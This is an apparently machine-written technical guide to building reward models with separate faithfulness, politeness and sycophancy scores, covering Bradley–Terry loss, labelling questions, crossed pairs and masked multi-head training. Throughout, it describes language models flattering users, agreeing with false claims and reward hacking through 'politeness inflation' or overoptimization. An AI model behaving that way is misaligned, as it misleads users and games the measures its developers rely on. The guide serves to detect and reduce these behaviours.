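# Reward models with separate scores for faithfulness, politeness and sycophancy, and how to weight them

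## What a reward model does and what the three scores measure

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number meant to reflect the reply's quality. Developers use this number to pick the best of several replies from a language model, or to train the language model to write higher-scoring replies. Most reward models return one number for overall quality, but a reward model can also return separate scores, such as for faithfulness to a source, politeness, and sycophancy (agreeing with or praising the user beyond what the evidence supports). The developer then has to decide how much each score should count.

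Suppose a user gives a chatbot the summary of a clinical trial in which a treatment cut symptoms by 12%. The user writes that they read the figure as 21% and asks the chatbot to confirm it. It might reply in any of these ways:

| Reply | Faithfulness | Politeness | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction: "No. It was 12%. Read it again." | High | Low | Low |
| Courteous correction: "Thanks for checking. The figure is 12%; those digits are easy to swap." | High | High | Low |
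| Vague hedge: "The summary does describe a fall in symptoms, though the exact figure deserves a careful look." | High, if silence is no fault | High | Disputed |
| Warm agreement: "Yes, exactly, 21%! You have a great eye for detail." | Low | High | High |

The courteous correction does well on all three scores, so any sensible rule would put it at or near the top, and the weights hardly matter when it is available. They matter more when the language model has produced only the other replies. The blunt correction is accurate but may put the user off, while the warm agreement is pleasant but leaves them with a figure nearly twice the real one. The hedge is hard to rank because it contains nothing false but still leaves the user believing 21%.

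### From a reply to a number

Most of a reward model is an ordinary language model, called the backbone. It processes the prompt and reply together and turns them into a vector of features, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A small layer called a head then multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results to give one score. In the usual version, which Lambert explains step by step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the head uses the backbone's internal state at the end of the reply. With 4,096 features, three heads add only about 12,000 weights to a backbone that has billions. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses one head for overall preference and several for single attributes, all on the same backbone.

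The heads learn from comparisons. A rater looks at two replies to the same prompt and marks which is better on a stated quality, and the two replies with their label make a preference pair. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links such labels to scores. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%. For a difference of 0.5, e^(−0.5) is about 0.607, and 1/1.607 is 62%. A difference of 2 gives 88%.

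Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable under the formula. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. If A scores 0.5 higher than B, the loss is 0.47 when the rater picked A and 0.97 when the rater picked B. When the rater picked B, training narrows the gap between the two scores or reverses their order. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A politeness score of 3 therefore has meaning only in comparison with another reply's score.

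The formula also makes an assumption about people. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one version, in which every reply has a fixed true score, each rater perceives that score with a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. Under this assumption, 62% is the share of raters who would prefer A. Sun and colleagues add that the exact scores don't matter for picking the best reply, as long as their order is right. This is true of a single score, but when a developer adds several scores together, the sizes of the gaps matter too, because a large gap in politeness can outweigh a small one in faithfulness.

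### Selecting with the score and training on it

The simpler way to use a score is best-of-N, in which the developer samples N replies to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that this doesn't change the language model. If none of the N replies corrects the user politely, best-of-N can't return one that does.

The other use is reinforcement learning, which does change the language model. The model under training, which researchers call the policy, writes replies, receives scores for them, and shifts towards the kinds of reply that scored well. Left alone it can shift too far, into text that scores highly and reads badly, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

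objective = average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over replies the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two behave identically. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. According to Lambert, most implementations as of 2026 include this penalty.

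The best possible policy under this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β). Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the warm agreement and the blunt correction, the warm one scores 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. The best policy then favours the warm agreement by e^5 to 1, or about 148 to 1, so a 62 to 38 split among raters has produced a model that almost always agrees. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it pushes the model in that direction.

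Reward hacking is raising the reward model's score without raising the quality that the score is meant to measure. For example, a politeness head that relies on thanks and apologies will reward a reply that repeats them excessively. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list "politeness inflation" beside sycophancy among the surface traits that policies exploit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking more broadly, to include the neglect of qualities that nobody measured. Usefulness could be neglected in this way, because none of the three heads measures it.

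Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised replies against the small models, and scored the results with both. Typically, the small model's score keeps rising while the large model's score peaks and then falls (Lambert, *Lecture 9*). The same lecture covers the best-known case outside the laboratory, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 because it validated nearly anything users wrote.

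### Faithfulness, politeness and sycophancy

Faithfulness is how far the source supports the claims in a reply. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, distinguishes two kinds of failure. A reply can contradict the source, as the warm agreement does, or add something the source doesn't support, such as a claim that the treatment works best in older patients when the summary doesn't mention age.

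Faithfulness to a source is different from truth. Suppose the summary misprints the trial's result of 21% as 12%. Then "12%" is faithful but false, while "21%" is true but unfaithful. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) grades the two separately and uses "factuality" to mean consistency with established knowledge. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a geography benchmark, gives every claim one label for where it came from and another for whether it is correct. A faithfulness head rewards claims that match the source even when the source is wrong, so its score is adequate for summaries but a weak guarantee that medical advice is correct.

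Under the *MAM-AI* rule, omission and refusal are unhelpful but not unfaithful, because they invent nothing. A vague hedge therefore gets full marks for faithfulness. Many automatic measures behave the same way, because they split a reply into single claims and report the share that the source supports. A reply with one safe claim scores 100%, while a reply with five claims, one of them unsupported, scores 80%. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tested how this affects model rankings on motor-racing strategy and weather, using a complete list of the relevant facts. Requiring replies to cover those facts as well reversed the ranking. A builder who keeps the narrow definition of faithfulness needs another way to penalize omissions and refusals.

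Politeness is how courteous the wording is, whatever the reply's position on the facts. Much of the research starts from Brown and Levinson's 1987 theory, which *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) summarises. The theory holds that people have "face", a public self-image, which requests or criticism threaten. A speaker can make the request or criticism bluntly, affirm the listener, play down the imposition, or only hint. The blunt correction uses the first of these strategies, and the vague hedge is close to the last. The courteous correction has the same content as the blunt one but also affirms the user.

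The theory also explains why politeness easily turns into agreement. Contradicting someone threatens their face, so people soften the contradiction with hedges or, as *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) notes, sometimes leave it out. In some cognitive models, reviewed in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), a polite speaker gives up some information to please the listener. A separate politeness head has to be designed to break this link, so that a courteous "no" gets the same politeness score as a courteous "yes".

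Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user beyond what the evidence supports. A higher score means more sycophancy, so developers subtract it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with three conditions that must all hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-description; the reply shifts towards that cue; and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or due correction. Warmth alone does not meet this test, and neither do all errors. A reply of "15%" that no user cue prompted is unfaithful, but it doesn't defer to anyone. A reply can also be faithful and still flatter the user, as in "What a brilliant question! It was 12%."

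A model can flatter a user without falsely agreeing with them, or falsely agree without flattering, as *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) looked for this difference inside language models. It compared praise, agreement with users who were right, and sycophantic agreement, such as accepting a user's belief that 18 − 12 is 5. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's internal states with and without it, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost the same in early layers but distinct by the middle layers, while the direction for praise was distinct throughout. Shifting the internal state along one direction changed that behaviour and had little effect on the others.

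The backbone probably has features that a sycophancy head can use to distinguish false agreement from deserved agreement, at least on questions the model can answer correctly. But a single head combines flattery and giving in to pressure in one score, so a drop in that score doesn't show which of the two decreased.

Sycophancy labels can also partly measure politeness. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, studied comments telling Reddit users that they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. They had a language model rewrite the comments to acknowledge the user's perspective without changing the verdict, which stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. Scores on four common indicators of "social sycophancy" still rose substantially. Across human and model replies that found the user in the wrong, the indicators' total correlated with receptiveness at 0.64. The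 indicators include validation and indirectness, so they partly measure courtesy. A sycophancy head trained on such labels would give courteous corrections higher scores, and subtracting those scores from the reward would push a policy towards bluntness.

Researchers disagree most over how to score a vague hedge. For Li and colleagues, omitting a correction can count as a shift towards the user, so a hedge can be sycophantic. The grading instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) class a reply that changes the subject or pleads ignorance as neutral, though they are strict about "You are right" before a correction. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) falls in between, counting shifts from a correct answer to "uncertain" separately from open agreement. The stricter view seems safer for a reward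 model. If a hedge counts as faithful, polite and free of sycophancy, it does perfectly on all three scores, and a policy trained on them will learn to hedge.

### What a single overall score hides

Suppose a developer skips these distinctions and asks raters which reply is better overall, and 62% pick the warm agreement over the blunt correction. The reward model learns to score the warm reply 0.5 higher. That gap depends on how much inaccuracy courtesy can make up for, but no rater set that trade-off, and the developer can't read it off the model. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists honesty, tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the interface they used among the things a reward model compresses into one number.

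The compression into a single score follows a rule that a developer would be unlikely to choose deliberately. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters apply different criteria and the data doesn't record which, Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives across all voters. If some raters judge accuracy and others judge manners, the weight of accuracy relative to manners depends on how many raters judge each and on which other replies are in the pool.

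Public datasets differ in how much they favour agreement with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic grader to measure how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public site vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. These averages are modest, and some of the agreement is deserved because users are often right. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, however, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The same training code could therefore produce a reward model that favours validating such claims or one that leans slightly against it, depending on the dataset. Datasets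 also differ on politeness. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that general arena votes, unlike the other datasets it examined, do not appear to favour polite models.

Asking raters about their priorities doesn't recover the rate either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them with their ratings of 29,347 replies. Length, formatting and refusal wording, which the survey never asked about, tracked the ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the attributes it did ask about. People who valued an attribute tended to favour models that others perceived as strong on it, but their stated priorities were too coarse to predict which concrete features they would rate highly.

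With separate heads the exchange rate becomes a setting. In the simplest version,

combined score = (w₁ × faithfulness) + (w₂ × politeness) − (w₃ × sycophancy)

and the three combination weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ state how much each quality counts. Raters' habits still shape each head from the inside, so the weights govern only what passes between heads. But a developer who decides that faithfulness should count double can change one number, and best-of-N selection follows it from the next request. With a single overall score, the same decision would take new labels and a new reward model. A policy already trained on the old weights needs another round of training in either case.

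## Writing the labelling questions and collecting the comparisons

The labels alone determine which head scores faithfulness, which scores politeness and which scores sycophancy. If raters answer every question from one general impression of a reply, the three heads will learn nearly the same score, and changing their weights will have little effect. Carefully written questions help prevent this, but the choice of which replies to pair matters at least as much.

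### Three questions and what each leaves out

A rater who sees a source, a user's message and two replies could answer these questions:

| Quality | Question | What the rater should ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Going by the source alone, which reply makes claims that the source supports better? | Outside knowledge, tone, agreement with the user, omissions |
| Politeness | Which reply has the more courteous wording? | Whether the reply is right and whether it agrees with the user |
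| Sycophancy | Given the notes on what the user believes and what the evidence supports, which reply goes further towards the user than the evidence allows, by agreeing, praising or holding back a correction? | Warmth, thanks, apologies, and agreement that the evidence supports |

For politeness, it helps to have raters assume that what both replies say is justified, so that a reply that says no can tie with one that says yes. To guard against politeness inflation, the instructions should also state that repeating an apology doesn't make a reply more polite.

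The faithfulness question is hardest for raters who know the subject. When the source gives a wrong figure, an expert will want to reward the reply that gives the correct one, but must mark that reply as less faithful.

Raters need the notes to answer the sycophancy question, because agreeing with the user is sycophantic only when the user is wrong. The question asks them to pick the more sycophantic reply, so a rater who quickly clicks the better reply reverses the label. A few pairs with obvious answers will identify raters who have the scale backwards.

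Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues' *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) tested statements about sycophancy on 877 people who read conversations with a chatbot. The study cut 30 candidate statements to eight, in three groups: uncritical agreement ("Supported A's viewpoint"), obsequiousness ("Showed excessive flattery") and excitement ("Appeared excited to engage with A"). A builder can use the obsequiousness statements almost unchanged. The agreement statements need a qualifier about evidence, because supporting a user who is right is not a fault. The excitement statements are best left out because they describe tone. Excitement correlated with perceived empathy at 0.45 in both studies that used the final scale, while obsequiousness barely correlated with it.

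### The halo effect

Even when the questions are well worded, a rater who likes a reply tends to rate it more favourably on every attribute. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It produces unusually strong correlations between attributes, but these can also occur without it, because a good reply is often good in several ways.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of 21,362 replies on five attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the replies, with at least three rating each one. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness, alongside the figures from the earlier dataset *HelpSteer* (2023), which had one rater per reply. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between raters that is 0 at chance level and 1 when they always agree.

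| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between raters, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute the 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness to nearly every reply being coherent, which leaves factual accuracy to largely decide which ones help. This is plausible and requires no halo effect, but a rough calculation suggests that the two scores share some of their error. Two ratings with independent errors can't correlate more strongly than their reliability allows. Agreement between raters was 0.79 for each score, which gives the average of three raters a reliability of about 0.92, slightly below the observed correlation. So people who overrated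 a reply's helpfulness probably tended to overrate its correctness too. A halo effect would produce this, and so would a rater missing a factual mistake and therefore lowering neither score.

The 0.06 for verbosity is more encouraging. People can apparently rate a quality that is visible on the page without being swayed by their overall opinion of the response. Politeness may be more like verbosity than correctness, but HelpSteer2 has no politeness or sycophancy ratings to check this against.

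Raters' explanations are a weak check for a halo effect. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected overall preferences on the same replies, with written reasons. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reports that style came up in only 5.9% of those reasons and sycophantic factors in 1.4%. But the annotators had been told to concentrate on substance, and they may have followed that instruction in their explanations while still choosing the reply that pleased them.

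The simplest precaution is to give the three questions to three different groups of raters, and not to ask any of them which reply is better overall. With three raters per question, each pair needs nine judgements. The order of the replies should also be random. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, though stronger models may have written more of the second replies.

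### Building crossed pairs

Using separate raters for each quality can't remove correlations between the qualities in the replies themselves. Suppose the more sycophantic reply is also the warmer one in 95 out of 100 pairs. A sycophancy head that measures only warmth will then predict 95% of its labels correctly, so training will do little to correct it.

If two qualities correlate at 0.94 and both follow a bell-shaped distribution, the reply that is better on one quality is worse on the other in only about 11% of random pairs. In most of those pairs, the two replies are close on at least one quality, and labels are least reliable when replies are close. A crossed pair deliberately combines a reply that is much better on one quality with a reply that is much better on the other.

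For the trial example, in which the source says 12% and the user believes 21%, the construction goes like this:

1. Fix the content. Write down the claim that each version must make: "the figure is 12%" for the correction and "the figure is 21%" for the agreement.
2. Vary the tone with the content fixed. Write the correction once bluntly and once courteously, and do the same for the agreement. Each of these two pairs differs only in politeness.
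3. Vary the content with the tone fixed. Compare the two courteous replies with each other, then the two blunt ones. These pairs differ in faithfulness and sycophancy but tie on politeness.
4. Combine the two. Set the blunt correction against the courteous agreement, and the courteous correction against a blunt agreement such as "21%. Obviously."

Both pairs in step 4 are necessary. If the dataset only compared blunt corrections with courteous agreements, the more polite reply would always be the more sycophantic one, so the politeness and sycophancy heads would learn the same distinction.

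After step 4, the less faithful reply in a pair is still always the more sycophantic one, because every unfaithful reply so far has given in to the user. Two more kinds of pair help separate faithfulness from sycophancy. In one, the user has named no figure, and one reply gives 15% by mistake. In the other, both replies correctly give 12%, but one adds praise that the user hasn't earned.

| Pair | More faithful | More polite | More sycophantic |
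|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction, courteous correction | Tie | Courteous correction | Tie |
| Courteous correction, courteous agreement | Correction | Tie | Agreement |
| Blunt correction, courteous agreement | Correction | Agreement | Agreement |
| Courteous correction, blunt agreement | Correction | Correction | Agreement |
| Right figure, unprompted wrong figure | Right figure | Tie | Tie |
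| Right figure with thanks, right figure with unearned praise | Tie | Tie, if well matched | Praise |

Researchers already hold tone fixed in this way. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed users' views with a neutral one and a challenging one, and gave all three the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. Identical instructions don't guarantee identical tone, so raters should still check a sample. The content can also change unintentionally, as it did in a few of the comments that Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite. Replies should also be matched for length, because courteous replies tend to be longer and a head can learn to score length instead of courtesy.

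No ratio between the kinds of pair is established, but the design gives a reasonable one. Two contents in two tones make four replies, which form six pairs: two that vary only tone, two that vary only content and two that vary both. A thousand prompts yield 6,000 pairs, 2,000 of each kind. Adding a thousand pairs of each of the two extra kinds brings the total to 8,000. HelpSteer2-Preference kept 7,118 pairs, and a reward model trained on them and the earlier ratings led a public leaderboard in October 2024. That model learned only one score, so 8,000 is a starting point.

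A similar number of ordinary pairs should come from the policy itself, because the heads will have to score its replies as well as constructed ones. The user should be right in perhaps half of the prompts. Otherwise the sycophancy head can succeed by treating all agreement as sycophantic.

### Ties and questions that don't apply

Crossed pairs produce many ties, which most preference datasets avoid. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gave annotators no "equally good" option, to discourage neutral answers. They then averaged the three most similar judgements on each pair, dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three differed widely, and dropthe 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero (no preference). Kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Forcing a choice also revealed small differences between responses. Annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

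For an overall preference this works well. For a single quality it invites the halo back in, since a rater who must choose the more polite of two equally polite replies will probably choose the one they like. The three questions therefore need a "no difference" button. The Bradley–Terry loss can use the answer by treating a tie as half a win for each reply:

loss for a tie = −½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d)

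where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. A tie on politeness between a courteous "no" and a courteous "yes" thus teaches the head directly that agreement earns nothing.

A tie is different from a dispute. If three raters all see no difference, the tie label is reliable. If one picks A, one picks B and one abstains, the average is the same, but this doesn't show that the replies are equal. The pair should be sent to more raters or removed from the training set.

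Some questions don't apply to every comparison. The faithfulness question doesn't apply when there is no source, and the sycophancy question usually doesn't apply when a user asks for something like the boiling point of ethanol, because the user has expressed no belief or hope to defer to. Raters should leave such labels blank, and training should skip that head's loss for the pair. Recording a tie instead would push the two responses' scores together for no reason.

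### Sycophancy without a false statement

The sycophancy question works best when there is a fact to check. Much of what people ask chatbots has none, as when someone describes a quarrel with a sister and asks for advice. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built a benchmark for these cases from the idea of "face". They describe four kinds of social sycophancy:

- Validation is reassuring users about their feelings or perspective, even when this does harm.
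- Indirectness is offering vague suggestions where the user needs clear guidance.
- Accepted framing is working within a doubtful premise without questioning it. For example, a user who has nearly been hit by a car asks how to become more fearless, and the reply gives tips.
- Moral sycophancy, or moral endorsement, is taking the user's side in a conflict whichever side that is.

Across 3,027 requests for advice, 11 language models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They were indirect in 84%, compared with 21%, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. In the models' advice, validation correlated with indirectness at only 0.19 and with accepted framing at 0.00. A label for validation therefore doesn't indicate whether a reply accepts the user's framing.

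Adding all four to the sycophancy question would be a mistake, though, because validation and indirectness partly measure courtesy. An earlier version of the work, *Social Sycophancy* (2025), classed validation and indirect language as matters of wording, and moral endorsement and accepted framing as matters of substance. Under the grading instructions in *ELEPHANT*, "I'm sorry to hear this" counts as validation and "You might want to try..." counts as indirectness. A builder who wants the sycophancy head to ignore tone should add accepted framing and moral endorsement to its question, and count validation and indirectness only when they replace a correction the user needed.

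Raters can't identify moral sycophancy from a single reply, because the user may be in the right. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 Reddit conflicts in which readers had sided with the poster, and had a language model retell each from the other party's point of view. On average, the models they tested told both parties that they weren't in the wrong in 48% of cases. Labellers comparing two replies to a retelling can mark the one that clears the narrator as more sycophantic, because readers had found that person at fault. The readers' verdicts are a convenient standard, but they come from one largely Western online community and don't establish who was morally right.

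Ordinary preference data is poorly suited to training these separate scores. Cheng and colleagues found slightly more validation and indirectness in the replies that people preferred, and no significant difference in how often those replies accepted the user's framing. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the lack of an overall difference in framing masks opposite patterns in the two halves. Preferred replies accepted the framing more often in the "helpful" half (79% against 60%) and less often in the "harmless" half (31% against 49%), probably because many preferred replies in the "harmless" half are refusals.

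### People and language models as raters

Language models are cheap enough to label every pair, but a model that labels one set of replies well may not do as well on another. Cheng and colleagues had three expert annotators and GPT-4o grade 150 replies for each of three kinds. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, applied the same instructions to 100 replies from four newer chatbots. The figures are kappas.

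| Comparison | Validation | Indirectness | Accepted framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between people, *ELEPHANT* | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o with the human majority, *ELEPHANT* | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Between people, Klem and Peters | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o with the human consensus, Klem and Peters | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

The annotators in *ELEPHANT* had discussed their disagreements after a pilot round, which may explain part of the drop in agreement between people. GPT-4o also labelled 52% of the replies on which Klem and Peters' two annotators agreed as accepting the framing, while the annotators labelled 30% that way. Anyone who uses a language model for this label should first compare its labels with human labels on replies from their own policy.

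Language models may also show a stronger halo effect than people. Rehani and colleagues had people and language models rate chatbots set up either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge them. On a five-point scale, people rated the flattering chatbot about 0.4 points higher on excitement, while GPT-4, Claude and Gemini rated it 1.9 to 2.2 points higher. The models seem to have inferred the excitement from the sycophancy. This may be partly because their instructions told them to rate the chatbot's "sycophancy" on every item. A politeness prompt should therefore never mention sycophancy, and each question should go to the model in a separate call, with the two responses shown in both orders. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite earlier work that found a position bias of between 25% and 75% in model judges.

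For faithfulness, it makes sense to have a language model check each claim against the source and people review a sample and the disputed cases. Reviewers also need training. In HelpSteer2, agreement on correctness rose from 0.47 to 0.72 after clearer guidelines and the removal of unreliable annotators. Politeness labels should come mainly from people who resemble the intended users, because what counts as polite depends partly on those users. For sycophancy, people should label accepted framing and moral endorsement until a model has matched their labels.

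### One politeness label for many cultures

Intended users may disagree with one another. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on social situations from 19 cultures. In one situation, colleagues in Germany give someone a farewell present, and the norm is to open it in front of them. General reward models preferred a reply that was courteous but broke this norm, advising the person to thank everyone warmly and open the present later in private.

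The researchers had each reward model pick the best of 16 replies on a separate benchmark, CultureForest. Random choice scored 56.9, and all seven general reward models did worse, including one with 70 billion parameters. The CRISP model, with 4 billion, scored 60.2. It also came first on the researchers' own benchmark, but that benchmark used the same kind of automatic grader that had supplied the model's training labels.

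A politeness head that scores only wording should give the same score to opening a present now and opening it later. Whether the behaviour is proper is a separate quality, and a builder who needs to measure it should add a fourth question instead of broadening the politeness label.

Groups of raters can also disagree about which wording is more polite. Suppose that 80% of raters in one group find a hedged correction more polite than a direct one, and 80% in another group of equal size find the direct one more polite. Separate Bradley–Terry models would put the two replies 1.39 points apart, in opposite directions. If the labels are pooled, they split 50 to 50 and the gap is zero, so the politeness head scores the replies equally even though both groups care about the difference. If all the raters live in one country, as in HelpSteer2, the head learns that country's manners.

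To avoid this, a builder can record where each rater comes from and include the user's cultural setting in the prompt, as Yuan and colleagues do. The head can then score the same sentence differently in different settings. This requires enough raters from each culture, and it risks treating individuals as typical of their country, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Where the setting is unknown, it is better to leave pairs on which the groups disagree out of the politeness data than to record them as ties.

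## Training three scoring heads on one shared model

After labelling, the builder needs a network that returns three scores for each reply and a loss that trains each score on its own labels. The equations are short, but it is harder to decide how much of the backbone to train and whether the three qualities can share it without making one another's scores worse.

### The network and its loss

The heads work from the backbone's internal state at the last token, or word fragment, of the reply. That state depends on every token before it, so it can carry information about the source and the user's message too. The standard recipe, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes, applies the loss only at that last token and discards the outputs at all the others. Call the state there h. Each head is a list of weights, v, with one weight for every number in h:

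faithfulness = v_F · h

politeness = v_P · h

sycophancy = v_S · h

The dot means "multiply item by item and add up". Many implementations also add a constant to each score, which has no effect here because the loss uses only differences between scores.

For one head and one pair, let d be reply A's score minus reply B's. Let y be 1 if the raters chose A, 0 if they chose B and ½ for a tie. The loss is then

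ℓ(d, y) = −y ln σ(d) − (1 − y) ln σ(−d)

which is the Bradley–Terry loss with a tie counted as half a win for each reply. The full loss adds up the three heads:

L = Σₖ λₖ × [ Σᵢ mᵢₖ ℓ(dᵢₖ, yᵢₖ) / Σᵢ mᵢₖ ]

In this formula, k indexes the heads and i indexes the pairs in a batch, the small group of pairs that the model processes between updates. The mask m is 1 if raters labelled pair i on quality k and 0 if they left it blank. The loss weight λ sets how much each head contributes. If a batch has no labels for a quality, the code should skip that head to avoid dividing by zero.

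Two bugs are easy to introduce. The first is filling blank labels with zeros and not masking them, which teaches the head that reply B won every unlabelled comparison. The second is flipping the sycophancy labels during training. The sycophancy head should learn to score the more sycophantic reply higher, because the combined score already subtracts its output. Flipping the labels as well makes the combined score reward sycophancy.

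Masks work at scale. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained on 569,000 samples covering 19 attributes, with each sample labelled for only some of them. They average the loss over each sample's labelled attributes, whereas the formula above averages over each head's labelled pairs. The difference matters when some heads have far fewer labels than others. Suppose all 16 pairs in a batch have politeness labels and only two have sycophancy labels. Averaging within heads makes each sycophancy label count eight times as much as each politeness label. Dividing both sums by 16 would weight all labels equally, but the sycophancy head would then have only about an eighth as much influence on the backbone as the politeness head.

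### One update, worked through

In the crossed pair from the clinical trial example, reply A is the warm agreement ("21%") and reply B is the blunt correction ("12%"). Suppose that early in training all three heads respond to general pleasantness and score reply A 0.5 higher than reply B.

| Head | Labelled winner | Loss | Size of gradient | Effect on the gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Warm agreement | 0.474 | 0.378 | Widens |
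| Sycophancy | Warm agreement | 0.474 | 0.378 | Widens |
| Faithfulness | Blunt correction | 0.974 | 0.622 | Narrows |
| Any head, if the label were a tie | None | 0.724 | 0.122 | Narrows |

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the gap d, and equals σ(d) − y. For politeness, a gap of 0.5 gives the warm agreement a 62.2% chance of being preferred, so the gradient is 0.622 − 1 = −0.378. The faithfulness head ranks the two responses in the wrong order, so its gradient is larger. If it had scored the blunt correction 2 points higher than the warm agreement, its gradient would have been only 0.119.

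In plain gradient descent, the politeness weights then change by

step size × 0.378 × (h_A − h_B)

and the politeness gap grows by the step size × 0.378 × the squared distance between the two feature vectors. With a step size of 0.001 and a distance of 10, the gap rises from 0.5 to about 0.538. With a distance of 2 it rises to only 0.5015, although the head was equally wrong in both cases.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that this happens in practice. They grouped pairs by how wrong the reward model was about them, and within each group the gradients still grew with the distance between the replies' features. Updates were weakest for reasoning tasks, where a correct program might be paired with a copy that has one logical error. Two sentences that differ only in "12%" and "21%" are a similar pair. The faithfulness head may therefore learn least from some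 of the pairs that best isolate faithfulness. A courteous and a blunt reply differ in many words, so they probably produce larger updates.

The proposed remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by that pair's own distance. It consistently improved the reward models across two small backbones and two datasets of 80,000 pairs each, with gains of over 5% on reasoning tasks. It needs no extra pass through the backbone, so it adds little computation. But it amplifies mistaken labels on near-identical replies, so it suits carefully labelled crossed pairs better than scraped preferences.

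The worked pair also affects the backbone, which receives the sum of the three heads' gradients, each multiplied by that head's weights. While the heads still have nearly the same weights, these terms mostly cancel (0.378 + 0.378 − 0.622 ≈ 0.13). The updates to the heads' own weights don't cancel this way, so a crossed pair separates the heads before it changes the shared features much.

### Loss weights are not combination weights

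The loss weight λ_P controls how strongly mistakes about politeness shape the network during training. The combination weight w₂ controls how much the finished politeness score counts when a developer compares replies. Changing w₂ takes a second. Changing λ_P means training the reward model again, and doubling it doesn't double the influence of politeness on the combined score. (It may stretch the politeness scores somewhat, which is one reason why the heads end up on different scales.)

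Giving faithfulness a loss weight of 3 makes sense only if its head would otherwise learn too little, even if faithfulness is the most important quality. How important a quality is doesn't determine how hard it is to learn. If politeness errors have too little influence on the shared model, the politeness scores will be noisy, and that noise will enter the combined score whatever importance the developer gives to politeness.

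If the backbone is frozen, the loss weights λ have almost no effect. The heads share no trainable parameters, so λ changes only the size of each head's updates, and common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel this change by rescaling the updates.

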